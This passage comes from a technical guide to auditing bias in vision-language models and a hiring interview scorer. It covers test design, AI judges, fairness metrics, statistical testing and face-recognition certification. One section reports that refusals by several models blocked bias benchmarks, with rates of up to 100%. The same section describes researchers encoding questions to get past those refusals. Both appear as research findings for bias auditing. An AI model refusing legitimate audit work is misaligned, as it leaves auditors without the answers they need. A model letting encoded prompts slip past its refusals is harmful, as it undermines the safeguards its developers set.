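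| No transfer to other parties or access by them | Keep the labels from the software provider |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting the labels |
| Written reasons for using the data | Record why each trait was strictly necessary |

The ban on access by other parties could exclude outside auditors, because Article 4a gives permission to providers and deployers and does not mention auditors. A hired auditor might count as part of the chain's own operation under data protection law, but the wording leaves this uncertain. It would be safer for the chain's analysts to run the auditor's code and hand over only totals. The auditor would then have to trust the chain not to alter the data, which makes the audit less independent.

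Deletion also makes repeat audits harder. Once the chain has corrected a bias against Muslim applicants, it must delete the labels it used to find that bias. To check later whether the correction still works, it must collect new labels and justify the collection again.

### Privacy against measurement

The first argument for privacy is that a list of applicants' religions or disabilities can't leak if nobody has made it. Pseudonyms give little protection to the only Sikh applicant at a small branch. Applicants who take this risk may also gain nothing, because correcting the bias will mostly help later applicants. The EDPB and EDPS say that exceptions to the general ban on processing such data should stay narrow to prevent abuse.

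The case for measurement is that an employer can't find a gap between ethnic groups if it doesn't know who belongs to them. Without that information, the gap will continue, and the employer can cite privacy as a reason not to look. The EDPB and EDPS accept part of this argument. They warn that if efforts to find and correct bias fail, the bias may pose a wider risk to the people the system later assesses, and even to society.

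Using volunteers and synthetic applicants resolves part of the conflict between protecting privacy and testing for bias. For example, a test transcript can mention a same-sex partner without requiring any real applicant to reveal their sexual orientation, so auditors should not collect that information from real applicants. The privacy argument is weaker for ethnicity, because an artificial test can miss the combined effects of accents, names, lighting and recruiters' decisions. Collecting voluntary ethnicity labels is justified if the scorer affects thousands of jobs and the chain can keep the labels away from recruiters.

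A dataset's owner could also run tests for outside auditors on traits it withholds, without releasing the labels. For example, Sony could run an auditor's test on FHIBE's disability labels and return only averages for groups large enough to conceal any individual, provided that participants had agreed to this use.

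## Designing prompts and tasks that reveal bias

After gathering test images, an auditor has to decide what to ask the system about them. A model that describes a photograph neutrally may still favour men when it has to choose between two people, so the audit's result depends partly on the question.

### Five kinds of test

The table gives an example of each test for the retail chain's interview scorer or the model behind it.

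| Test | Example | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text association | Score a photograph against "an honest person" and "a dishonest person" | Links between groups and words in a contrastive model |
| Forced choice | Show two applicants and ask "Which one is more competent?" | Which group the model favours when it must pick |
| Open description | "Describe this applicant." | Stereotypes and omissions that nobody listed in advance |
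| Counterfactual pair | Show one applicant with and without a headscarf, and ask for a communication rating each time | The effect of one visible trait |
| Deployed task | Run whole recordings through the scorer with the chain's own prompt and pass mark | Differences in who would get an interview |

Hamidieh and colleagues used an association test when they searched for "terrorist". These tests can mislead because a photograph nearly always matches one caption slightly better than another, even when neither fits. A tiny but consistent gap between groups would count as a skew, though it might never change which pictures a search returns.

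A forced-choice task shows only the direction of a model's bias. Some models also tend to choose the first or left-hand option, so an auditor should show every pair in both orders.

Open descriptions cover everything else in the picture as well as the person. For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Six models described each photograph 16 times. The words that set each group's descriptions apart included "laptop" and "desk" for Asian people, "peppers" and "burger" for Black people, and "books" and "bakery" for Hispanic people. With so few photographs per combination, a couple of cooks holding peppers could produce such a difference. Gemini's distinctive words for white people included "nowitzki", probably because it recognised the basketball player Dirk Nowitzki.

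The models also mentioned race often when describing Black and Asian people but much less often when describing white people, a difference that background objects can't easily explain.

Counterfactual pairs remove most background differences, but only if the edit changes nothing except the intended trait. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) changed the colour of one garment in pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. A pink hat roughly halved one model's internal association between construction workers and men. If an image editor turns a man into a woman and also brightens the clothes, the auditor can't tell which change affected the rating. People should therefore check the pairs for unintended changes before the test.

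Testing a system on its deployed task comes closest to the decision that matters, but reveals the least about causes. Rounding a system's scores can also hide small effects that can still decide the outcome for applicants close to the pass mark. An auditor can use the deployed task to find out whether there is a gap, and counterfactual pairs to find out why.

### Comparing two people in one picture

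VIGNETTE, which Raj and colleagues published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, is one of the largest forced-choice tests. Its more than 30 million paired images show people doing 75 activities, such as cooking and programming. The researchers asked the models four kinds of question:

- Factual: what is each person doing?
- Perception: who is struggling with the activity, or better at it?
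- Stereotype: which of two faces belongs to the honest or competent person?
- Decision: "Who should I hire as a cook?"

The models' answers depended on who else was in the picture. They more often judged Vietnamese, Indian and Native American people to be struggling when a person from a Western country stood beside them, but their judgments of Western people did not change in the same way. An audit that always uses white men as the comparison could therefore get different results from one that compares every group with every other.

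The models' stereotypes also did not predict their decisions. The models stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people heavily but often selected them for roles. They rated Germans and Greeks as capable but seldom chose them. This may be because training against discrimination affects answers about hiring more than answers about who is struggling, though the study did not test this. An auditor who had asked only the stereotype questions would have predicted the wrong hiring decisions for several groups.

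In the test by Raj and colleagues, the answer options named each person's identity, so a model could react to a word such as "blind" without using the picture. When they replaced the identity labels with "the left person" and "the right person", many identities kept similar selection rates, but some rates changed greatly or reversed. Models can also confuse left and right, so neither format is clearly better. An auditor should try both and treat a result that appears in only one as uncertain.

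The researchers also ran Llama-3.2 with and without the pictures. With the pictures, it selected British and other European people more often, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people less often. This comparison takes little extra work and shows whether an image adds to a bias that the text already produces.

### Direct questions and indirect tasks

Huang and colleagues used their photographs to compare direct questions with tasks that reveal bias indirectly. They asked models to pick a person's income, education, politics and religion from a list. LLaVA and Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned men higher incomes than women. GPT-4V labeled almost everyone Christian, while LLaVA assigned religions by ethnicity.

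The indirect task was to complete a personal information form with 20 entries, five of which the researchers had filled in at random. The form contained no photograph, so this part tested associations between written traits. The researchers found 370 pairs of traits in which one entry strongly changed the other, and asked three people to rate each link from 1 (no bias) to 5 (severe bias). The ratings were needed because some links are reasonable. A person under 18 is probably a student, for example, but the raters classed the inference that an athlete is Christian as biased.

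Huang and colleagues conclude that the models showed more bias in descriptions and forms than in answers to direct questions. Part of that difference arises because GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer at least 98.8% of the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as unbiased.

To get past the refusals, the researchers also sent the questions in an encoded form. Gemini and GPT-4V then answered the multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o still declined. In a separate test, models had to say which of two people earned more. The researchers repeated each question with the wording and picture order reversed, and counted how often the model seemed to favour the same person both times. Gemini's rate rose from 7.1% of pairs to 30.0% when the questions were encoded. But random answers would produce the same pattern in half the pairs, so the increase may partly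 reflect errors in decoding the questions. The rate also doesn't show whether the model favoured men or white people. Recruiters don't send encoded questions to an interview scorer, so the result is weak evidence about the system they use.

A model may be right to refuse, as when a recruiter asks it to guess an applicant's religion. But a refusal leaves no answer to compare, so an audit should report refusals separately and never count them as evidence of fairness. It should also compare refusal rates between groups. If a tool describes 95 of 100 white people but only 80 of 100 Black people, Black people get worse service, even if every completed description is neutral.

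### A test that avoids refusals

In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hirota, Boone and colleagues at NVIDIA show how much refusals have undermined older tests. They ran 300 prompts from each of four existing benchmarks: SBBench, ModScan, VLA-gender and Pairs. The table gives the share of prompts that produced no usable answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | InternVL3.5-38B (open) |
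|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 80% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 63% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 71% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 61% |

These figures include "Unsure" answers as refusals, although "Unsure" is often the correct answer to such questions. They show that the benchmarks no longer allow reliable comparisons between groups on these models, not that the models behaved badly.

Hirota and colleagues instead attach a photograph as if it showed the user, then ask for something unrelated to that person. A typical prompt begins "I've attached my photo" and requests a short story about an imaginary person. None of the five models checked for refusals declined any of these prompts. The researchers argue that a person's knowledge and interests cannot be inferred from their face, so a fair model's answers should not vary with the user's gender or race.

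They tested 20 models with face photographs from the FairFace dataset on three tasks:

- Stories: the model wrote one story for each of 500 photographs per group. Another model extracted each character's job, field of study, personality, education and family situation.
- Explanations: the model explained 120 college-level terms, such as "entropy", to 100 users per group. Another model judged which group's explanation was the most technical.
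- Exams: the model answered 100 multiple-choice questions in each of six subjects, and the researchers compared its accuracy between groups.

#### Total variation distance

The study scores all three tasks with total variation distance, which measures how far one set of shares is from another. Suppose 40 stories feature an engineer, 28 of them written for men and 12 for women. The shares are 70% and 30%, each 20 points away from an even split. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.20.

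The largest possible distance for two groups is 0.50, reached when all the engineers appear in stories for one gender. Dividing 0.20 by 0.50 gives 0.40, which the study reports as 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. For two groups, the score equals the difference between their percentage shares, here 70 − 30 = 40.

| Model | Stories: gender | Stories: race | Explanations: gender | Explanations: race | Exams: gender | Exams: race |
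|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

GPT-5's gender score of 14.5 means the average trait in its stories split about 57 to 43 between male and female users. The split for InternVL3.5-14B was 74 to 26. GPT-5's exam score of 0.5 would correspond to accuracies of about 80.4% and 79.6%, a difference few users would notice.

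Across all the models, the average score was 27.2 on stories, 4.7 on explanations and 1.5 on exams. The four commercial models averaged 19.0 on stories, compared with 29.3 for the 16 open ones, but they were almost equal on explanations. Models' scores on different tasks were only weakly correlated, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21.

#### What the scores leave uncertain

Chance can inflate the story scores. The overall score is an average that gives every job equal weight, however few stories mention it. If a job appears in only four stories, a model that ignored the photographs would score 37.5 for that job on average, because four random assignments often split unevenly. With 100 stories, the average chance score falls to about 8. Hirota and colleagues don't report how a fair model would score by chance, so part of GPT-5's 14.5 may be noise. An auditor can estimate the chance score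 by shuffling the gender labels among the stories many times and recalculating the score each time.

The method also misses stereotypes that don't depend on the user. The story prompt asks for the character's gender, and a model might reasonably match it to the user's. If that model then makes most female characters nurses, it gets a high score. But a model that ignored the photograph and always made female characters nurses would score zero. Comparing the jobs of female and male characters would reveal the stereotype in both models.

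Newer models have replaced the GPT and Claude versions in this study. Raj and colleagues ran a smaller forced-choice test on GPT-5.2, two Gemini 3 models and Qwen3-VL-30B, using 100 paired images of people cooking. The models still tended to select disabled and ill people less often, but their choices differed for many other groups. The pairs contain only 200 people across eight dimensions of identity, so the results for any single identity are weak evidence. These models are no longer the latest either, so an auditor has to test the version the deployer uses.

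Whether the photo-as-user method measures a relevant harm depends on the product. If a tutoring chatbot gives girls simpler physics explanations than boys, it harms its users directly. For the retail chain, the recruiter is the user and the applicant is the subject, so a story about an imaginary mechanic is weak evidence of who gets an interview.

An auditor could adapt the method by pairing the same written answer with different applicants' photographs and instructing the scorer to mark only the text. If the marks vary more across photographs than across repeated runs of an identical input, the scorer is using information it was told to ignore.

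### Whether a cheap test can replace the real task

A high correlation between association tests and tests of a whole product would save auditors a lot of work, because association tests take far less effort. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in a model's internal representations and bias in what it retrieved. The study covered BLIP-2 and two versions of CLIP, with six groups defined by race and gender.

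In one experiment, the researchers compared each photograph with the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words on a list, such as "happy" and "sad". They then used each photograph to retrieve 500 short texts and measured how positive they were. For 1,000 photographs of Black women, for example, they checked whether those closest to the negative words also retrieved the most negative texts.

The average correlation of 0.83 is weaker support for quick tests than it appears. Both measurements rely on the same similarity scores, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. The researchers respond that the link is not automatic, because it varied between groups and fell as low as 0.51 for Asian men in one BLIP-2 test. But that variation is also a reason not to rely on the average. Also, 42 of the 114 analyses behind the average were baseline checks, such as whether positive pictures retrieved positive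 words.

The correlations also compare photographs within one group. They show which pictures of Black women retrieve negative texts, but not whether a larger gap between Black and white women in the first test predicts a larger gap in the second. The study cites earlier work that found weak or inconsistent links after developers trained models further for a particular task.

An association test is a reasonable first check for an image search tool that uses an unmodified contrastive model. For an interview scorer, it can only suggest where to look for bias in the full system.

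### Associations that direct questions miss

Tests can also examine how the numbers a generative model uses to represent each patch of a picture change from layer to layer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found the 20 gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", whose representations in the model were closest to each patch's, and calculated the balance between male and female words.

They applied this method to four small open models, using 60 generated images for each of 15 occupations. The people's faces were hidden or missing, so nothing showed their gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender, but the fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did. When told to guess "male or female", all four usually answered male, even for many jobs that women mostly do. The models labeled 88–97% of the hairdressers male, though 92% of US hairdressers are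 women.

For hairdressers, florists and several other occupations, the model's middle layers favoured female words, but this association faded or reversed in the final layers, before the model answered "male". An auditor who read only the descriptions would have found no gender association, and one who used only forced choice would have found a male one, so both would have missed the female association in the middle layers.

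This matters most when a company uses the internal numbers directly, for example to rank or search for pictures, because the model then writes no answer. For a system that produces only text, an internal association is a warning that other prompts might bring it out. The researchers found some evidence that internal associations affect answers. When they added a female direction to the middle layers, a model switched its answer from male to female, while a random change of the same size did not cause the switch. But the layer-by-layer scores depend on the method used to match picture patches with words, and the researchers didn't test alternatives.

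Internal tests are also a poor guide to reducing bias. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the activity in one layer at a time and measured how much the model's answers about gender and occupation changed. They then tried to reduce bias by intervening at six layers of LLaVA-1.5. The correlation between a layer's sensitivity and the reduction in bias was only 0.33, and intervening at the second most sensitive layer produced almost no improvement. Six layers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result shows that a fix needs its own test. Outside auditors usually can't run internal tests on commercial models because the providers don't give them access to the models' internal activity.

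### Changing the wording and repeating the test

A small change in wording can alter an answer. Raj and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 three versions of each question, such as "Who should I select as a chef?" and "Who should be chosen for the role of chef?" For this question, all three versions got the same answer 66% of the time. For the other questions, the figure ranged from 59% to 70%. The researchers describe their prompts as robust, but a hiring answer that changes in about a third of cases is too unstable for an audit to rely on one wording.

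Some of these changes may come from chance rather than wording. Generative models often generate each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raj and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which allows different answers to an identical prompt. An auditor can separate the two causes by running each version of the prompt several times. The main test should use the deployed system's temperature, because setting it to zero would hide variation that real applicants face.

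Suppose the interview scorer's ratings of one recording vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the auditor runs two versions of a recording once each, a 3-point difference could easily be chance. Running each version 40 times and comparing the averages reduces the typical random error in the difference to about 0.9 points, so a 3-point gap would be hard to explain by chance.

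Repeated descriptions of the same photograph don't replace photographs of additional people. VisBias collects 16 descriptions per photograph, or 11,200 per model, but from only 700 photographs. If the cook in one photograph is holding peppers, all 16 descriptions of it may mention them.

### Using a model as judge

Researchers often use another model to score written answers because people can't read thousands of them. Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025), in *Bias in the Picture*, asked 15 VLMs open questions about news photographs, using 1,343 image-question pairs, and had GPT-4o rate each answer for bias from 0 to 100. Accurate descriptions can still contain stereotypes. Phi-4 had the highest score for faithfulness to the pictures, 81.7, but also one of the higher bias scores, 17.1. Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest bias score, 9.5, but a faithfulness score of only 69.0.

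The bias scores are hard to interpret. The scoring guide labels scores of 10–29 "slight" bias, and most of the models' averages fall in that range. A 3-point gap between two models may be due more to how GPT-4o, the judge, scores different wording than to any harm. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge has biases from its training and may miss or exaggerate subtle harms.

A biased judge can make an audit show a gap between groups that does not exist. Suppose a VLM writes 100 descriptions of women with headscarves and 100 of women without, and 10 in each group contain a stereotype. The judge finds all 20, but also wrongly flags 9 neutral descriptions that mention a headscarf. The audit would then report bias rates of 19% and 10% for a model that treated both groups alike. The judge would still be right in 191 of 200 cases, or 95.5%, so an auditor needs to check its errors separately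 for each group.

Narrow questions make AI judges more reliable. Hirota and colleagues asked their judge only which explanation used more technical language. They hid the users' gender and race from it and shuffled the order of the explanations, and it agreed with people in 97 of 100 gender comparisons. When they changed the model that extracted traits from the stories, the bias scores of the models being tested barely changed (correlations of 0.96 or higher). But agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, because models trained on similar text can share a bias.

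To check the interview scorer's written comments, the auditor could hide each applicant's name and photograph from a judge and ask it whether the comment mentions appearance, accent or family. People from the affected groups should then read a random sample of the comments about each group, including some the judge did not flag, because checking only flagged comments would not reveal what the judge missed.

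## Choosing metrics and stating uncertainty

A test of the retail chain's interview scorer counts who passed and who failed. The same counts can make the system look fair or unfair, depending on which rates the auditor compares.

### Metrics for a pass-or-fail decision

Suppose the scorer assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and an expert panel that never sees the scores judges who is qualified. The base rate (the share of a group that is qualified) is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

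| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Total who pass | 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

These counts are enough to calculate five metrics.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | All who pass ÷ everyone in the group | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1.00 | 0.53 |
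| True positive rate (TPR) | Qualified who pass ÷ all qualified | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Unqualified who pass ÷ all unqualified | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Qualified who pass ÷ all who pass | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, or 0.20 in both groups.

The scorer's impact ratio of 0.53 fails the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 and which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The rule can be too lenient. A system that passes 98% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects people in the second group at five times the rate.

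Calibration concerns the scores behind the decisions. If a score is meant to be a probability, it is calibrated when P(qualified | score = s, group) = s for every score s in every group. For example, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 should be qualified in every group. The interview scorer's ratings from 0 to 100 are not probabilities, so the auditor would check the weaker condition that a given rating, such as 70, goes with the same chance of being qualified in both groups.

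All of these metrics assess decisions or scores. Written descriptions need measures of content, such as total variation distance.

### Why the metrics conflict

The scorer has the same error rates in both groups, but a pass is less reliable for group B. Only 67% of group B applicants who pass are qualified, because the group has fewer qualified people and more unqualified people who might pass by mistake. Recruiters who notice this may start to distrust everyone from group B.

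Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the conflict follows from arithmetic. For any classifier and any group with base rate p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

To raise group B's PPV to 0.89 while keeping its TPR at 0.80, the scorer would have to lower the group's FPR to 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.025. Unqualified applicants in group A would then be four times as likely to pass as those in group B. When base rates differ, a system can't equalise PPV, TPR and FPR unless it produces no false positives or no true positives.

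Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: calibration in each group, equal average scores for qualified people in both groups, and equal average scores for unqualified people in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

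Suppose qualified people have the same average score, y, in both groups, and unqualified people have the same average score, x. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate p, the share of its members who are qualified. So py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). With base rates of 50% and 20%, x must equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the scores predict perfectly who is qualified.

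A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how much fairness metrics can conflict. It gave calibrated scores to 20,000 people in two equal groups and passed everyone who scored above 0.50. The positive predictive values were close, at 73.1% for the first group and 68.5% for the second, but the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates were 28.2% and 52.6%.

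Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brought its error rates close to the first group's but reduced its PPV to about 54%, by Chouldechova's formula. A person in the second group with a 35% chance of being qualified would now pass, while a person in the first group with a 45% chance would fail. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for employment tests by race or sex.

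A provider cannot reasonably cite these results to excuse the gaps an auditor finds if one group has both a lower TPR and a higher FPR than the other, since improving the system for that group could reduce both gaps.

### Which error harms whom

Since a system usually can't satisfy every metric, the auditor should start with the error that most harms the people it affects.

For a system that reads medical scans, the worst error is usually a missed disease, so the audit should first compare false negative rates among people who have the disease. False alarms can lead to unnecessary biopsies, so the audit also needs a limit on false positives.

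In police face matching, a false positive can put an innocent person in jail. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a false match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. A false negative can leave a dangerous suspect free. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) propose weighting each error by the harm it does to society. An audit of database searches should count errors per search, using the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

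Equal error rates can produce unequal harm. If police scan 10,000 people from one group and 40,000 from another, and wrongly flag 0.1% of each, they wrongly flag 10 people in the first group and 40 in the second. The audit should therefore report the number of people wrongly flagged as well as the rate.

An employer using the interview scorer may worry most about interviewing unqualified people, but the main harm to applicants is losing an interview. The audit should therefore prioritise TPR, the share of qualified applicants who pass. It should also report selection rates, which require no judgement about who was qualified. The panel's judgement may favour one group, and an employer rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have performed.

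Positive predictive value (PPV) matters most to whoever acts on a positive result. A police officer who knows that only one match in five is correct has a reason to look for other evidence.

### Thresholds and rare errors

Disparity changes with the threshold. The retail chain's higher pass mark, for example, lowered the impact ratio from 0.90 to 0.61. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which covers automated tools for human resources, warns that false positive rates depend on the threshold and can be manipulated. An auditor should therefore test at the threshold the deployer uses and at a few nearby ones.

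Auditors should also not fit a separate threshold to each group unless the real system does. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 19795-10, the standard on demographic differences in biometrics, recommends one threshold for all groups, and that separate thresholds make results look fairer than they are.

When errors are rare, the ratio between two groups' error rates can lead to the opposite conclusion from the difference between them. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) asked nine open generative VLMs to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two face images were to show the same person. It then compared false match rates across four ethnic groups. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that a model accepts as one person.

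For FaceLLM-8B, a model specialised in faces, the gap between the highest and lowest group false-match rates was 4.2 percentage points when the threshold allowed 10% false matches overall. When the threshold allowed 1%, the gap shrank to 1.2 points, but the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest rose from 1.61 to 4.91. At 0.1%, the gap was 0.2 points and the ratio was infinite, because at least one group had a rate near zero.

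The choice between them also changes which model looks fairest. The table uses each model's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts different people as often as it wrongly rejects the same person. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal these rates are across all the groups, with 0 meaning they are equal.

| Model | Equal error rate | Largest difference in false match rate | Largest ratio | Gini |
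|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 2.0 points | 1.53 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 2.38 | 0.167 |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 3.3 points | 1.40 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 points | 1.35 | 0.059 |

FaceLLM-8B is fairest by difference, while Qwen2-VL-2B is fairest by ratio and by Gini, although it is wrong about a third of the time. A poor model can look fair by failing every group at similar rates, as with Llama-3.2-Vision in *FairLens*. An audit therefore needs a minimum accuracy for every group as well as a limit on the gap between groups. It should also report each group's rate so that readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio.

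Another problem is that some generative VLMs output only a few of the scores available to them. One of the nine models gave only two different scores and had to be excluded, and three others gave too few to set a threshold as strict as 0.1%.

### Whether a gap could be chance

A different sample of applicants would have given different pass rates. The pooled two-proportion z-test measures how surprising the observed gap would be if the true rates were equal:

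z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the combined pass rate. For groups A and B, p is 69/200 = 0.345, so z = 0.21 ÷ 0.067 = 3.1. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about twice in 1,000 samples. This probability is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

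A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how large the gap might be. The usual 95% interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The confidence interval for the difference in pass rates between groups A and B runs from 8 to 34 percentage points. The scorer clearly passes group A more often, but 100 people per group are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

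Both formulas assume that each person counts once and independently of the others, so an auditor can't treat 40 runs of one recording as 40 applicants. Counterfactual pairs also break this assumption because the same person appears in both versions. For these, the auditor should use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different outcomes. If 30 applicants pass only without a headscarf and 12 pass only with one, z = (30 − 12) ÷ √(30 + 12) = 2.8.

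The formulas also become unreliable when a group has few passes or errors. In the face-matching test, one ethnic group had about 670 comparisons. Even if all of them had paired different people, a 0.1% false match rate would have produced less than one false match on average, so an infinite ratio at that threshold is not evidence of extreme bias. When an auditor finds no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials.

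### Why "no significant bias" does not mean equal

Statistical significance depends on both the sample size and the size of the gap. In the invented results below, the auditor decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 5 points in either direction.

| Group 1 passes | Group 2 passes | Gap | p-value | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 14 points | 0.16 | −2 to 30 points | Inconclusive |
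| 920 of 2,000 | 900 of 2,000 | 1 point | 0.53 | −1.6 to 3.6 points | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,400 of 100,000 | 0.6 points | 0.007 | 0.2 to 1.0 points | Significant, but equivalent within 5 points |

In the first row, the impact ratio is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule, and the true gap could be as large as 30 points. A provider could still truthfully report "no statistically significant bias". The test had little power, or chance of detecting a real gap. If the true pass rates were 50% and 36%, a test with 50 people per group would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 196 people per group.

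In the last row, by contrast, the gap is almost certainly real but small in practical terms. It is still harmful, because 600 fewer people in the second group pass. The provider should remove the gap if it can do so easily.

The last two columns show an equivalence test. The auditor starts by assuming that the gap between groups is too large and looks for evidence that it isn't, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that the groups are equal. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +5 points and the other against −5. Both succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits. A provider with a small sample therefore can't pass merely because the test found no evidence of a gap.

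The auditor should justify the margin, since a wide enough one would let almost any system pass. A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable when about half of applicants are selected. If 6% of one group and 1% of another are selected, the gap is also five points, but the impact ratio is 0.17. When selection rates are low, the auditor should set a margin for the ratio instead, for example by requiring the lower end of its confidence interval to be above 0.8.

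Equivalence tests need many participants. If both groups truly pass 45% of the time, an auditor needs about 1,700 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points. A smaller study can still find a large bias, but if it finds none, the report should give the confidence interval and call the result inconclusive. Smaller subgroups and repeated comparisons make equivalence even harder to show.

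### Certifying face recognition when metrics disagree

Certification turns these choices into a label that buyers rely on. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, certifies systems that check whether a selfie matches an identity document. Its *Bias in biometrics how organizations can launch remote identity verification confidently* describes comparing false rejection rates by skin tone, age and gender with a 6% benchmark, using at least 50 people per group. FIDO chose the benchmark to keep the chance of wrongly finding a group different below 5%.

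That protects vendors from false alarms but leaves unknown how often the test would miss a real problem. If 50 people made one attempt each, a system with a true rejection rate of 8% for their group would still measure at 6% or less about 43% of the time. Several attempts per person would change this figure, but less than the same number of attempts by new people. The bias test also doesn't measure false matches, so a certificate isn't evidence that impostors succeed equally often against every group.

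Fime, a company that tests biometric products, worked with academic partners in 2026 to compare 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that different metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right one depends on the type of bias. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) presents the research as showing why no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Sanon works at Fime, which has a commercial interest in more thorough testing, but simple arithmetic supports the main point.

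Suppose one system has error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 4% for four groups, and another has rates of 1%, 4%, 4% and 4%. In both systems, the largest difference between groups is 3 percentage points and the largest ratio is 4. The Gini coefficient is 0.32 for the first system and 0.17 for the second, so the second looks more equal even though three groups have the higher error rate instead of one. A metric based on the best and worst groups ignores the groups in between, while the Gini coefficient can improve when more groups have high error rates.

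Another 2026 study is weaker evidence of disagreement. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tests a face recognition model and reports values of 1.10 to 1.14 on a new disagreement index, on which 0 means perfect agreement. Its four groups are based on the first letter of people's names rather than on demographics, and its results rank them in the same order, from best to worst, on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Applying the index to those results gives about 0.02 if accuracy is reversed so that low values are good on every metric, and 0.91 if it isn't. The high reported values may therefore come largely from counting high accuracy and low error as a disagreement.

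### A single overall score

A single score makes it easier for buyers and regulators to choose between systems or decide whether one passes. A fixed formula also stops a vendor from advertising whichever metric makes its system look best. Howard and colleagues argue that a usable score should reflect both kinds of error in an intuitive way, have a clear best and worst value, and work even if a group has no errors.

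They tested two earlier scores on error rates from 126 face recognition algorithms. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) takes the largest difference between groups in false matches and in false non-matches (failures to match two pictures of one person), averages the two with chosen weights, and subtracts the result from 1. The Inequity Rate (IR) takes the largest ratios between groups instead, raises each to the power of its weight, and multiplies the results. Neither score fully met the criteria, so they proposed a third, GARBE (Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability), which is a weighted average of two Gini coefficients.

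In an invented example, two systems each have a false non-match rate of 1% for one group and 2% for another. In the first system, the false match rates for those groups are 0.001% and 0.01%, while in the second system both are 0.001%. The two kinds of error have equal weight.

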